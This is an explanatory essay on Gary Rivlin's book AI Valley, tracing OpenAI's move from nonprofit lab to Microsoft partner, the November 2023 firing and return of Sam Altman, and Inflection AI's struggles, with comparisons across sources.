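# Gary Rivlin on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the November 2023 board crisis

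## Who Gary Rivlin is and how he reported AI Valley

In March 2025 the American journalist Gary Rivlin published *AI Valley*, a book about the commercial race in artificial intelligence that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He portrays OpenAI, the San Francisco company that made ChatGPT, as a laboratory whose founders meant to put safety before profit but which came to need so much money that profit took priority. The conflict became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back.

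Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In *How OpenAI Lost Musk and Took Aim at "Something Magical"*, an excerpt from the book, Rivlin traces the idea to a hotel meeting that summer, a few weeks after Musk had quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over whether AI would elevate humanity or doom it. The founding statement, which Rivlin (2026) quotes in *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups*, promised work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The directors were responsible for that purpose and had no shareholders to satisfy. They kept that duty after OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. KQED reported that the nonprofit's board and mission still governed the whole organization. Rivlin describes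 the founders as having "both eyes locked on AI safety", but the words he quotes from the statement concern benefit to humanity and independence from investors, so the directors' duty was wider than safety alone.

### From three start-ups to one investor

Rivlin has written about technology since the mid-1990s, for the New York Times, Wired and others. *Gary Rivlin*, a page announcing a talk he gave in Saratoga Springs in October 2025, describes him as a Pulitzer Prize winner and credits him with nine books before *AI Valley*. One of them, *The Plot to Get Bill Gates*, came out in 1999, when Microsoft was in his words "the boogeyman" of the industry. He left the Silicon Valley beat in the mid-2000s and returned more than fifteen years later. He had the dot-com boom for comparison, but his long absence may be part of why a well-connected guide appealed to him.

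Rivlin's guide was Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn. Rivlin got the idea for the book from an email Hoffman sent his contacts in 2022, announcing his first new company since LinkedIn. Hoffman had founded the company, Inflection AI, with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. At a public event in San Francisco in April 2025, recorded in Sandbox Labs AI's *AI Valley* (2025), Rivlin said he had planned to follow three start-ups: Inflection; Runway, a company founded by artists that turns text into video; and a third that he thought of as the underdog. He expected "the dorm room garage startup" story. Hoffman became the main character because Rivlin likes to tell a story through people, and Hoffman was involved in OpenAI, Microsoft, self-driving cars and Inflection.

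Rivlin says the reporting took more than two years. According to KQED's *Artificial Intelligence's Promises and Perils with Gary Rivlin*, he spent more than a year in the Bay Area shadowing founders and investors. While he was reporting, the cost of competing rose so fast that it changed his subject. He says in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 533* that a company needed tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train and run its models at the start of 2023, and billions, if not tens of billions, by the end of 2024.

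Most of that money goes on researchers, some of whom earn more than $1 million a year, and on compute, the computing power needed to train AI models and answer users' questions. Google and Microsoft can cover these costs from their reserves, but a start-up has to go back to investors. Rivlin's example is Inflection. In *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, his summary of the book, he writes that the company had raised more than $1.5 billion and that its chatbot, Pi, had millions of users. By early 2024 its founders estimated that they needed another $2 billion for the next twelve months alone, and perhaps $4 billion or $6 billion after that. Rivlin had set out to find the start-up that would become the next Google, but he came to fear that Google itself would take that place.

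OpenAI doesn't fit this argument well, because it was a start-up that did break through. Rivlin's explanation is that size also slows a company down, as he says in the interview highlights Michigan Public published as *'AI Valley' author worries there's 'so much power'*. Google had a reputation to protect and many layers of management to consult, while OpenAI had less at stake and could simply release ChatGPT. But OpenAI then had to keep raising money on a scale that almost no other young company has managed.

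Rivlin's *AI Valley* (2025) is about who can afford to build AI, and it treats OpenAI, including the events of November 2023, as one part of that story rather than its main subject. Of the nineteen chapters between the introduction and epilogue, one is called "DeepMind" and another "Pi", but none has OpenAI in its title. The subtitle names Microsoft and Google but not OpenAI. Of the three excerpts listed on Rivlin's page for the book, two are about Inflection and one is about OpenAI.

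### Hoffman's positions and the question of access

According to the book's blurb, reprinted on the Saratoga Springs page, Rivlin gained access to Inflection and OpenAI "through Hoffman". Hoffman had a stake in nearly everything that followed.

| Hoffman's position | Dates |
|---|---|
| Donor to OpenAI | from 2015 |
| Director of Microsoft | March 2017 to December 2026 |
| Director of OpenAI's nonprofit | about 2018 to March 2023 |
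| Investor in OpenAI's capped-profit subsidiary | from 2019 |
| Co-founder of Inflection AI | from 2022 |

Hoffman joined Microsoft's board the year after selling it LinkedIn, as Vanian (2017) reported in *LinkedIn Co-founder Reid Hoffman Just Joined Microsoft's Board*. He gives up the seat at this December's annual meeting. Microsoft announced his decision in a June filing and said it did not result from any disagreement with its executives (Reuters, 2026). For about five years he was a director of both OpenAI and Microsoft, which became OpenAI's largest backer, and in the last of those years he was also building a competitor to OpenAI. He could tell Rivlin a great deal about OpenAI's early funding and its dealings with Microsoft. But he had left OpenAI's board eight months before November 2023, so he was not in the room when the directors decided to fire Altman. He was still on the board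 of Microsoft, which offered jobs to Altman's staff.

The Big Think excerpt shows what this access gave Rivlin. It opens in 2018 with a "panicky call" from Altman to Hoffman. Musk, the main funder, was unhappy and was soon cutting off his support. Altman asked what to do, and Hoffman committed another $10 million and promised to help raise more. Few reporters get a conversation like that, but it is between two allies and about a man who had fallen out with one of them. Rivlin writes that Musk's solution was, "as invariably it is", to take over himself. He later refers to Hoffman's "largesse" and writes that "again, Hoffman proved pivotal" in the first commercial investment round. The excerpt presents the facts in the order and tone that Hoffman would, though they may all be right (Hoffman did put in the money and did join the board).

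A passage on open-source AI leans the same way. Hoffman opposed open-sourcing the largest models, which means publishing them so that anyone can copy and run them, because they would then be "available to criminals and terrorists and rogue states". In the 2026 adaptation of the book, Rivlin vouches for him by pointing to his eleven years on the board of Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the open-source browser Firefox, and includes no reply from the other side. He does not mention there that Hoffman had an interest in both OpenAI and Inflection, which kept their leading models closed. Hoffman's argument may still be a good one, but a reader would want to know about that interest.

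"Access journalism" is reporting that goes easy on a source to keep the source talking. None of the reviews Rivlin quotes on his page mentions it, which means very little because authors choose such quotes to sell books. Lee Hyang Hwi, in the Korean newspaper Maekyung, writes that the book "vividly shows the topography" of the Valley's AI business and calls it a masterpiece, and an Indian notice calls it a page-turning thriller. A tribute on the same page by the business writer Joe Nocera comes closer to the issue. He praises Rivlin as "an unusually empathetic" journalist who conveys what his subjects are "feeling and hoping and praying". A reporter can most easily extend that kind of sympathy to people who gave him interviews.

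There is also a fair amount of evidence that Rivlin's access did not bias the book. He did not write a success story for his main source. Inflection fails, most of its staff leave for Microsoft, and he reports that people on social media had never seen a founder leave a start-up quite like that. He remarks drily that only a venture capitalist could consider the limit on investors' returns in OpenAI's subsidiary a cap, and Hoffman was the venture capitalist who led that round. The book ends with notes on sourcing, which let readers check where a scene came from. Rivlin's general verdict, that safety now comes "a distant second" to making money, is unflattering to everyone who was making the money, including Hoffman and Microsoft. If his access biases the book, it mostly affects whose version of a scene the reader gets, and affects the conclusion much less. The book is therefore a better guide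 to how OpenAI looked to its investors than to how it looked to the directors who fired Altman.

### Doomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman also supplied some of the book's vocabulary. A doomer expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. "Zoomer" is Hoffman's word for someone who wants AI built as fast as possible without government restraint, usually called an accelerationist. A bloomer, also Hoffman's word, is optimistic about AI but also wants sensible safeguards. Hoffman and Rivlin both consider themselves bloomers.

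The labels are useful, but they come from a participant and place him in the reasonable middle. They also combine two separate questions, how AI will turn out and what governments should do about it. They have no obvious place for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but still wants strict rules, or for a director who has no settled view of AI's future but has stopped trusting the chief executive.

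Rivlin's views on AI risk are easiest to find in his interviews. He told the unSILOed podcast that he is not a doomer, but listed what does scare him: AI in weapons, AI in surveillance, and biased systems that help decide who gets a job interview or how long a prison sentence should be. According to an Audioboom episode summary for a radio series about the book, he dismisses "cinematic fears" of robots in favour of tangible risks such as privacy and copyright. The summary's wording makes him sound more relaxed than he is. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, he warns that someone could use AI to create a new pandemic or siphon a trillion dollars out of the world's monetary system. He differs from the doomers mainly in that the danger he sees is a person misusing a powerful tool.

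Rivlin favors light regulation of AI. At the San Francisco event he called for "modest regulations, modest rules", and he praised the Biden administration's "pretty gentle" requirements that developers of the most advanced models let outsiders test them for weaknesses and share the results with the government. President Trump has since repealed them. Part of Rivlin's argument is commercial. Companies want people to hand their personal affairs to AI assistants, but people will do so only if they trust the assistants. Rules can create that trust, as he thinks safety rules did for the railways in the nineteenth century.

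This is close to Hoffman's view but not identical. When Fortune (2025) pressed Hoffman on who should decide what gets built, he said he had never seen everyone decide such a thing together and that "broadly, the market can choose." He also said that AI was going to be built and that people could steer it. Rivlin agrees that AI is inevitable, but he wants schools, businesses and the public to join the debate now, and the state to set some terms.

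He has much less patience with the accelerationists. He told NPR that they often present their case as a matter of beating China, while the "real agenda" is that they stand to make billions and ultimately trillions of dollars and want nobody in the way. He offers no evidence about motives in that exchange, so this is the judgement of a longtime observer of the industry. It leads to what he calls perhaps his biggest fear about AI, "so much power in the hands of few people". His reporting supports that fear, because the costs he documents leave only a handful of companies able to compete. By early 2025 he thought the zoomers had won. He cited an international AI summit in Paris that February, where Vice-President J.D. Vance told delegates that nobody would win the AI revolution by "handwringing about safety", and where the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

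## How Rivlin explains OpenAI's turn from nonprofit laboratory to Microsoft's partner

Rivlin attributes OpenAI's change mostly to cost. The laboratory first relied on donations, but each technical advance made its work more expensive, until only one of the world's largest companies could pay for it. He tells the story through Musk's exit in 2018, the creation of the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In Musk's exit, though, control mattered at least as much as money.

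### Musk's departure in 2018

In 2018 OpenAI had little to show. Its researchers had tried AI on video games, as DeepMind had already done, and Rivlin thinks they spent too long on a robotic hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube. "We knew why we wanted to do it," he quotes Altman as saying. "But we had no idea how." Meanwhile DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, had beaten a world champion at the board game Go. Musk complained to Altman that OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind Google, and a large payment Musk was due to make was suddenly in doubt.

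Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in OpenAI and running it alongside Tesla and SpaceX, or folding it into Tesla, which was already working on self-driving cars. Rivlin writes that Altman refused because he did not want to work for a "famously mercurial boss" and imagined that most of the people he had recruited wouldn't either. Musk then left. He publicly cited a conflict of interest with Tesla but privately declared that OpenAI had no chance of success.

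Altman now had salaries to cover, which is why he made the panicky call to Hoffman. The further $10 million from Hoffman in 2018 could only have been a gift, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, though Rivlin describes it as an investment. Within the year Altman had stepped down as president of Y Combinator, a program that gives young companies seed money and training, to become OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman, whose apartment had been OpenAI's first office, became chairman of the board.

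Rivlin does not remark that Musk's first proposal would have required OpenAI to become, at least in part, a company with owners, since nobody can own a majority of a nonprofit. Musk made the proposal a year before Altman created a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI later used this point against Musk in a post titled *Elon Musk Wanted an OpenAI For-Profit*. It was fighting him in court by then and had every reason to present the matter that way, but Rivlin's account supports it. This evidence suggests that Musk and Altman fell out over who would run OpenAI, and it is hard to see either of them as the defender of the nonprofit.

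The sources also disagree about Musk's older quarrel with Larry Page. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) place an argument between them about AI at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Rivlin writes that the two reportedly stopped speaking over it, which would mean the friendship ended before OpenAI existed. Musk puts the break later. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, that the friendship broke over OpenAI itself and that "the key moment was recruiting Ilya Sutskever", a leading researcher at Google. Musk is better placed to know when the friendship ended. If he is right, the competition for scarce researchers did as much damage to the friendship as the philosophical disagreement.

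### Why gifts were no longer enough

Rivlin also uses Sutskever to show what talent cost, writing that OpenAI offered him $1.9 million a year "plus stock" to leave Google. American nonprofits must publish what they pay their top staff, and OpenAI's 2016 tax return supports the salary figure, listing a little over $1.9 million for Sutskever. The stock is harder to explain, since OpenAI had none of its own to give. At that salary, Hoffman's $10 million would have paid five such researchers for one year, with little left for computers.

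Compute cost even more, and a discovery at Google was about to push the price up. In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need," a paper on the Transformer, a new neural network design for processing language. A Transformer breaks text into chunks and works out how much each chunk should count in interpreting the others, and a language model built on it uses that context to predict what comes next. "Attention Is All You Need" argued for the design mainly on engineering grounds, though Rivlin writes that the researchers wanted AI to mimic the human brain. Older networks read a text one step after another, while a Transformer could process all of it at once during training. Developers could therefore spread the work over many chips, and a laboratory with more chips could train a bigger model. One OpenAI scientist told Wired that he had made more progress in two weeks with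 the new design than in the previous two years.

Rivlin compares this with the history he had covered. A dot-com company in the 1990s needed a lot of money for programmers and equipment. By the mid-2000s, a startup could hire abroad and rent computers by the hour, so a few people with a laptop could compete with a giant company. AI made large sums necessary again. Altman said in 2019 that the money OpenAI needed was "much more gigantic than I originally thought", and the company said publicly that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff.

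Given these figures, gifts on Hoffman's scale almost certainly could not pay for this. (A radio summary on Audioboom describes the early OpenAI as a "$10 million nonprofit endeavor", but that figure seems to be a garbled reference to Hoffman's one contribution.) Rivlin doesn't really ask whether OpenAI had to spend so much. He accepts Altman's premise that the mission required OpenAI to build the most powerful models itself. A laboratory that studied the safety of other people's systems would have needed far less money, but it would also have had less influence over what Google did, which was the founders' original worry.

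### How the capped-profit subsidiary worked

Altman's solution in 2019 was a capped-profit subsidiary. Its funding agreement had a warning across the top that the principles in OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of purpose, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

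An investor with a $10 million stake could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If the stake earned $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing.

Rivlin mocks the word "cap" with good reason. In the Newt's World interview *Gary Rivlin on “AI Valley”* (2025), he said that only the top venture capital firms earn 10 to 30 percent a year, or somewhat more. At 30 percent a year, $10 million grows to about $138 million in ten years and takes between 17 and 18 years to reach $1 billion. These are returns on whole funds. A single lucky investment can do far better, but very few come near the limit.

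A fair reply to Rivlin is that the cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AI that could do most human work and earned more than any company before it. A hundredfold return would then be a small share of the total, and the nonprofit would collect the rest. But the cap did almost nothing to change incentives before that point, because until a stake had grown a hundredfold, its owner gained from every extra dollar of profit as in an ordinary company. The real protection for the mission was the board's authority to put the Charter first, which depended on whether the directors could use it against investors.

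Hoffman told Rivlin that OpenAI had no business plan or product plan when it sought investors in 2019, so Altman asked him to lead the round to reassure the others. Hoffman called the investment a bet on OpenAI "being able to do something magical with AI". Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, recounts how the journalist Connie Loizos pressed Altman on stage that spring about how so "amorphous" a company planned to bring in revenue.

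### Microsoft's first billion and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By Rivlin's account in the Newt's World interview, Microsoft had started on AI early but chosen the wrong approach. Its programmers tried to write out rules for intelligent behavior, and after millions of lines this still did not work. When machine learning, in which a system learns from examples, began to overtake the rule-based approach, people at Microsoft resisted it. By 2019 the company's leaders could see that Google and others were ahead and that Microsoft would not catch up "the old fashioned way".

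Rivlin admires the terms of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Microsoft got a share of any profits and early access to the technology, and became the company other businesses went to to use it, all without insisting on buying OpenAI. It also rented computers to OpenAI, so some of the money OpenAI raised went back to its largest investor. Sandbox Labs AI quotes Rivlin as saying that Microsoft has "made a ton of money" from hosting AI models. OpenAI remained formally independent, but it now relied on Microsoft for capital, computers and a large part of its sales.

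The partnership's first big product was a tool for programmers. Around the time the two companies were finalizing their agreement, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-2, one of their early language models, had learned to write computer code without anyone teaching it. Rivlin writes that nobody could explain how. Microsoft had bought GitHub, a website where programmers share code, the year before. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, wanted to bring the discovery to its users. He called the product Copilot to make clear that it could help with a project but not complete one alone.

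Rivlin then writes that Copilot had brought in more than $100 million "within the year." The adapted excerpt runs these events together, so a reader could take the year to be 2019 or 2020. GitHub first showed Copilot to a limited group in 2021 and put it on general sale in June 2022, and it ran on a later and much stronger model than GPT-2. Copilot still matters to his argument because Microsoft was selling OpenAI's work before ChatGPT existed, so the commercial turn was well under way by the time the public noticed it.

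### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 with a research note on its website, but no press release or media event. Altman posted a link on Twitter inviting people to try it for free. The people who had built it insisted that OpenAI call it a "research project" rather than a product. According to Lessonist's *AI Valley by Gary Rivlin* (2025), an unsigned summary of the book, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot earlier that year to work on specialized models for law and medicine. Its staff returned to it when they heard rumors that a competitor might release something similar. They had a few weeks to get it ready, and many were not impressed with the result.

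ChatGPT had a million users in under a week and, by the same summary, 100 million within nine weeks. The larger number is an estimate by the bank UBS, based on web traffic. According to the summary, Twitter took two years and Facebook ten months to reach "that milestone", but those are the usual figures for their first *million* users. Facebook took more than four years to reach 100 million, which makes ChatGPT's growth look even more remarkable. The mistake may be the summarizer's rather than Rivlin's.

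In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 812 transcript* (2025), Rivlin says Google had a chatbot comparable to OpenAI's, called Meena, in 2020 but was afraid to release it. He attributes that fear to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because users had taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages. His point that only a start-up could take such a risk suggests that the partnership had another advantage for Microsoft, which after Tay could let OpenAI find out how the public would react.

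Rivlin gives two explanations of why OpenAI went ahead with releasing ChatGPT. His own is that OpenAI was "hearing footsteps" and wanted its chatbot out before anyone else's. The other comes from Altman, who said OpenAI could have kept working in secret until it had something astonishing, but that building advanced AI "in the basement" while the world walked along blindfolded would not have made it a good neighbor. Rivlin partly accepts this, writing that OpenAI forced society to start dealing with AI's risks and possibilities by releasing "an early, relatively tame version." At the San Francisco event he went further and said OpenAI had intended this. He compared ChatGPT to the first cars and airplanes, which people got used to while the machines were still crude and which became safer as rules and airbags followed.

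The two motives can both be real, and they explain different things. Fear of a rival explains the timing, especially if OpenAI revived a shelved project because of a rumor. Altman's reason fits the way OpenAI released it, free of charge and with prominent warnings about its errors. It also fits OpenAI's earlier conduct, since outside developers had been using its GPT-3 model since 2020. But Rivlin doesn't address a problem with Altman's reason. Early exposure is supposed to give people time to adapt, yet by Rivlin's own account the release started a race among all the large technology companies. The faster pace may have cancelled out whatever time the public gained by seeing AI early.

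### Microsoft's further billions and Google's stumble

The timing suited investors because the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index, had lost over a third of its value by late 2022, and Microsoft and Google were about to lay off 22,000 people between them. In January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a new investment in OpenAI, which Rivlin and most other writers put at $10 billion. That figure came from press reports, as Microsoft described the investment only as "multibillion" in its announcement. Microsoft also called the deal the third phase of the partnership, because it had made a second investment in 2021.

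In his interviews Rivlin usually skips that middle investment and goes straight from $1 billion to $10 billion, but in Info-Tech Research Group's *This Is Why Big Tech Is Betting $300 Billion on AI* he gives Microsoft's total as "around 15 billion or so". Microsoft has since put its total commitment at $13 billion. Microsoft is the better source for exact sums, though the differences don't change Rivlin's argument.

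In return, The Guardian reported, Microsoft got the right to use an improved version of OpenAI's technology in its search engine, Bing. Bing had only a few percent of the search market, so Microsoft could take a risk there that Google could not. Microsoft showed the new Bing to reporters in February 2023, and Nadella told an interviewer that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Fortune (2023) noted that the public could only join a waiting list at that point.

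Google had rushed to announce its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. According to the Lessonist summary, Google's engineers were still a week away from a prototype. In the promotional video, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell about 7.7 percent (reported as 7 percent in the summary and 8 percent in Fortune (2023)), erasing roughly $100 billion of market value.

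Rivlin often says that Google fell flat on its face every time it stepped on stage in these years. The Guardian's reporter was also unimpressed by Microsoft, noting that both companies' demonstrations contained embarrassingly basic mistakes. Investors punished only Google, which had a search business to lose. But the damage did not last, and Rivlin points out that Google's chatbot, since renamed Gemini, became one of the two or three most popular in the world because so many people already reach the internet through Google.

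OpenAI had no such business to fall back on. The write-up of the San Francisco event reports $3.5 billion in revenue and a $5 billion loss for 2023, or about $2.40 spent for every dollar taken in. The year is almost certainly wrong. In the Info-Tech interview, Rivlin dates revenue of "almost $4 billion" to 2024, and press reports in September 2024 said OpenAI forecast similar revenue and a $5 billion loss for that year. The write-up paraphrases Rivlin, so the error may not be his. At the time of the November 2023 board crisis, OpenAI was therefore a much smaller business than the write-up implies, and it needed Microsoft's money all the more.

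### Rivlin's portrait of Altman

In all three episodes, Rivlin shows Altman getting other people to commit. In 2015 he was largely responsible for finding OpenAI's researchers, a job he compared to the opening of a caper film, in which someone assembles a "ragtag crew of slight misfits". (According to Rivlin's other excerpt, Altman became chief executive only after Musk left, though the 2026 adaptation gives him that title in 2015.) After Musk's departure, Altman persuaded Hoffman to fill the gap and, a year later, to lend his name to a funding round that had no business plan.

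Altman turned down Musk, who wanted control, and accepted Microsoft, which at first asked only for access and a share of the returns. A radio summary on Audioboom traces his rise through Y Combinator. He had spent years there watching founders raise money, and by 2019 he was very good at it himself. According to the other Audioboom summary, Rivlin calls him a charming and brilliant strategist who now puts winning the race ahead of OpenAI's original safety mission.

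Rivlin is cooler about Altman when speaking for himself. Asked on the TWiT program which AI leaders he trusts, he said the simple answer would be the start-ups, but that Altman was "as much a creature of the valley" as the heads of Meta and Google. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* made a similar point to Altman directly, saying that behind the talk of safety and the good of humanity he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" who wanted to build a transformative technology. Such ambition doesn't rule out a sincere concern for safety, and Rivlin never quite claims that it does.

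## The firing and return of Sam Altman as Rivlin tells it

This section takes the outline of Rivlin's account of the board crisis from Lessonist's summary of the book and Audioboom's description of a radio interview. The wording is the summarizers', and they leave out most of the weekend. The section relies on news reports for the order of events and to correct the summaries on several points.

### The vote and the announcement

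OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a director at a Georgetown University research center on security and technology. Fortune (2023) noted that three more directors, including Hoffman, had stepped down earlier in the year. Because OpenAI had not replaced them, a majority took only four votes instead of the five that a nine-member board would have required.

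Sutskever and the three outsiders voted one by one to fire Altman on Thursday, November 16, in a 15-minute video call, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. They told Altman the next day. He asked "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, but within hours he changed his mind and began fighting them.

The board said in its public statement, reproduced in the blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The statement gave no examples. According to the Audioboom summary, the board accused him of giving "short shrift" to safety, but the passage quoted here doesn't mention safety. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board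 seat and was supposed to keep his job, but he resigned the same day.

Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Its executives learned of the firing one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited in *OpenAI’s meltdown* (Confino, 2023). The Lessonist summary says Nadella was blindsided and immediately called Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board and still had money in OpenAI. Rivlin was probably better placed to report this call than any other part of the story, because Hoffman was his main source. Hoffman has since said that he called around looking for an offense such as embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. Nadella also called D'Angelo, who told him little beyond what was in the press release.

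In public Nadella was calm. He wrote that afternoon that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and "full access to everything we need". Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's shares still fell 1.7 percent, cutting its market value by nearly $47 billion.

### Microsoft's offer

On Saturday Microsoft joined other investors in pressing the board to take Altman back. Neuron Makers' *Five Days*, an unsigned timeline, names Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital as leaders of that effort. Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, was in talks about bringing Altman and Brockman back. Altman visited the office over the weekend and posted a picture of himself wearing a guest badge.

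The directors refused to give in. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. By early Monday, Nadella had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and Microsoft offered jobs to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

According to the Audioboom summary, Nadella offered to hire the whole team "to stabilize the company's future." If "the company" means OpenAI, that is a generous reading, because OpenAI would have had almost nobody left if the team had accepted. The offer protected Microsoft, which would keep the people who built the technology whatever happened to OpenAI. Investors seem to have seen it that way. A Fortune headline that Monday credited Nadella with adding $63 billion to Microsoft's market value through a "poker move for the ages".

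Altman may never have become a Microsoft employee. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella avoided the question when a Bloomberg interviewer asked on Monday whether Altman was technically an employee. Nadella said that Altman was working with Microsoft wherever he was, that "surprises are bad", and that Microsoft would want changes in how OpenAI was governed. By then Nadella could treat Altman's return to OpenAI and his arrival at Microsoft as nearly equal outcomes.

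### The employees' letter

OpenAI's employees published their letter to the board on the same day. Counts of the signers differ mostly because people kept signing. On Monday, Confino reported over 500 signatures from a staff of 700. On Tuesday, Hagy (2023), also in Fortune, reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees were threatening to quit. The Lessonist figure of 745 out of 770, or about 97 percent, fits a late count. Audioboom's 700 looks like a rounded number of signers, though a reader could take it for the size of the staff. A later write-up by TWiT mistakenly gives the size of the whole staff, 770, as the number of signers.

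According to the Lessonist summary, the employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. In their letter, they also called on the directors to resign, writing that the directors' conduct had shown they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI." Murati signed first. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, also signed, and wrote online that he deeply regretted taking part in the decision.

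### The return and the new board

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday, November 21, California time, that it had agreed in principle to take Altman back. He and Brockman were celebrating online early on Wednesday, according to the Associated Press' *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023). The blog post *OpenAI Saga Part 4* lists the new board members as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

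| Director before the crisis | Part in the firing | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Lost his job and seat | Chief executive again, but without a seat |
| Greg Brockman | Lost his seat, then resigned | Back at OpenAI, but without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for it, then changed sides | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it | Left the board |
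| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |

The Lessonist summary says the restructuring removed the two members who had opposed Altman, but three of the four who voted against him left. The summarizer, or Rivlin, may have been thinking only of Toner and McCauley, since Sutskever had already switched to Altman's side. Readers of that version could easily miss that D'Angelo stayed on the board and that Altman came back without a seat, which he regained in March 2024.

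The settlement was a lopsided compromise. The employees had wanted every director to resign, but Altman had to accept a board that included one of the people who had fired him. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

### The share sale behind the $90 billion figure

Audioboom describes OpenAI as a "$90 billion startup" that the firing nearly destroyed. That figure is rounded up from the valuation in a tender offer that had not yet closed, which Confino puts at $86 billion. In the offer, investors would have paid a fixed price for some of the rights to future profits that OpenAI's employees held instead of ordinary shares.

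This kind of valuation assumes that every share of a company is worth the same as the few being sold. If investors pay $860 million for 1 percent of a company, its value on paper is $86 billion, though nobody has paid that much and perhaps nobody would. In a tender offer, the money goes to the sellers, so the sale would have made OpenAI's employees richer without giving OpenAI anything to spend on compute.

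On TWiT, Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who has written a book about OpenAI, explained the staff's position. "The employees were looking at millions of dollars each," she said, and they figured their equity would be worthless without Altman, who had built the relationships with investors. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, so he had less to lose from a collapse than many of his employees did.

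Employees also had reasons other than money to sign the letter. Altman was popular, and they had learned of his firing from a public announcement. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, says the directors had come to distrust him but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. The signatures don't show who thought the directors had behaved badly and who wanted to sell their holdings, and many signers presumably had both motives. The sale went ahead early in 2024, after Altman's return.

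### How the directors lost control

The directors were entitled to dismiss the chief executive. As Jones points out, none of them had a financial stake in OpenAI and none of its big investors had a say on the board. The directors did not have to get Microsoft's permission or even give it notice.

But the directors could not make anyone stay. A mass resignation is normally hard to organize because each person who quits gives up a salary without knowing whether the others will follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. The offer was also believable because Microsoft already owned the computers OpenAI trained its models on and had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, so the staff could have changed employers and carried on with much the same work.

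If they had done so, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company's value lay mostly in its staff. It would have had hardly any researchers left, and investors would have had little reason to buy rights to its future profits. Existing investors could see this as well as the staff could. Some were weighing legal action against the directors, Jones reported.

The weakness in the employees' threat, though, was that both they and Microsoft were better off if Altman returned. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, they would have given up the share sale unless Microsoft made up the difference, and Microsoft would have damaged its own $13 billion investment. Nobody knows how many of the signers would have left, and the directors might have refused to give in. But refusing would have risked OpenAI's existence, which was very hard to justify unless they thought its collapse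 would serve the mission better.

### Inflection's move to Microsoft

Rivlin's book pairs the board crisis with the end of Inflection. The Lessonist summary says the crisis "foreshadowed" Inflection's end, but Inflection's founders were worried at about the same time. Rivlin's excerpt in Bloomberg Businessweek opens with Hoffman and Suleyman discussing the company's uncertain future in the fall of 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft*, 2025). Rivlin writes that something about Inflection had seemed "can't-miss" since they founded it 18 months earlier.

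Inflection had famous founders and a valuation of $4 billion, but its chatbot, Pi, wasn't catching on quickly enough. In user surveys that fall, Pi had 2 percent of the market and ChatGPT had 52 percent, according to Lessonist's summary of the book. The same summary says the founders had raised $1.3 billion and needed another $6 billion to $8 billion. Both figures are probably compatible with those in Rivlin's own summary, because an earlier round of $225 million brings the total raised to about $1.5 billion, and the $6 billion to $8 billion covers more than the coming year.

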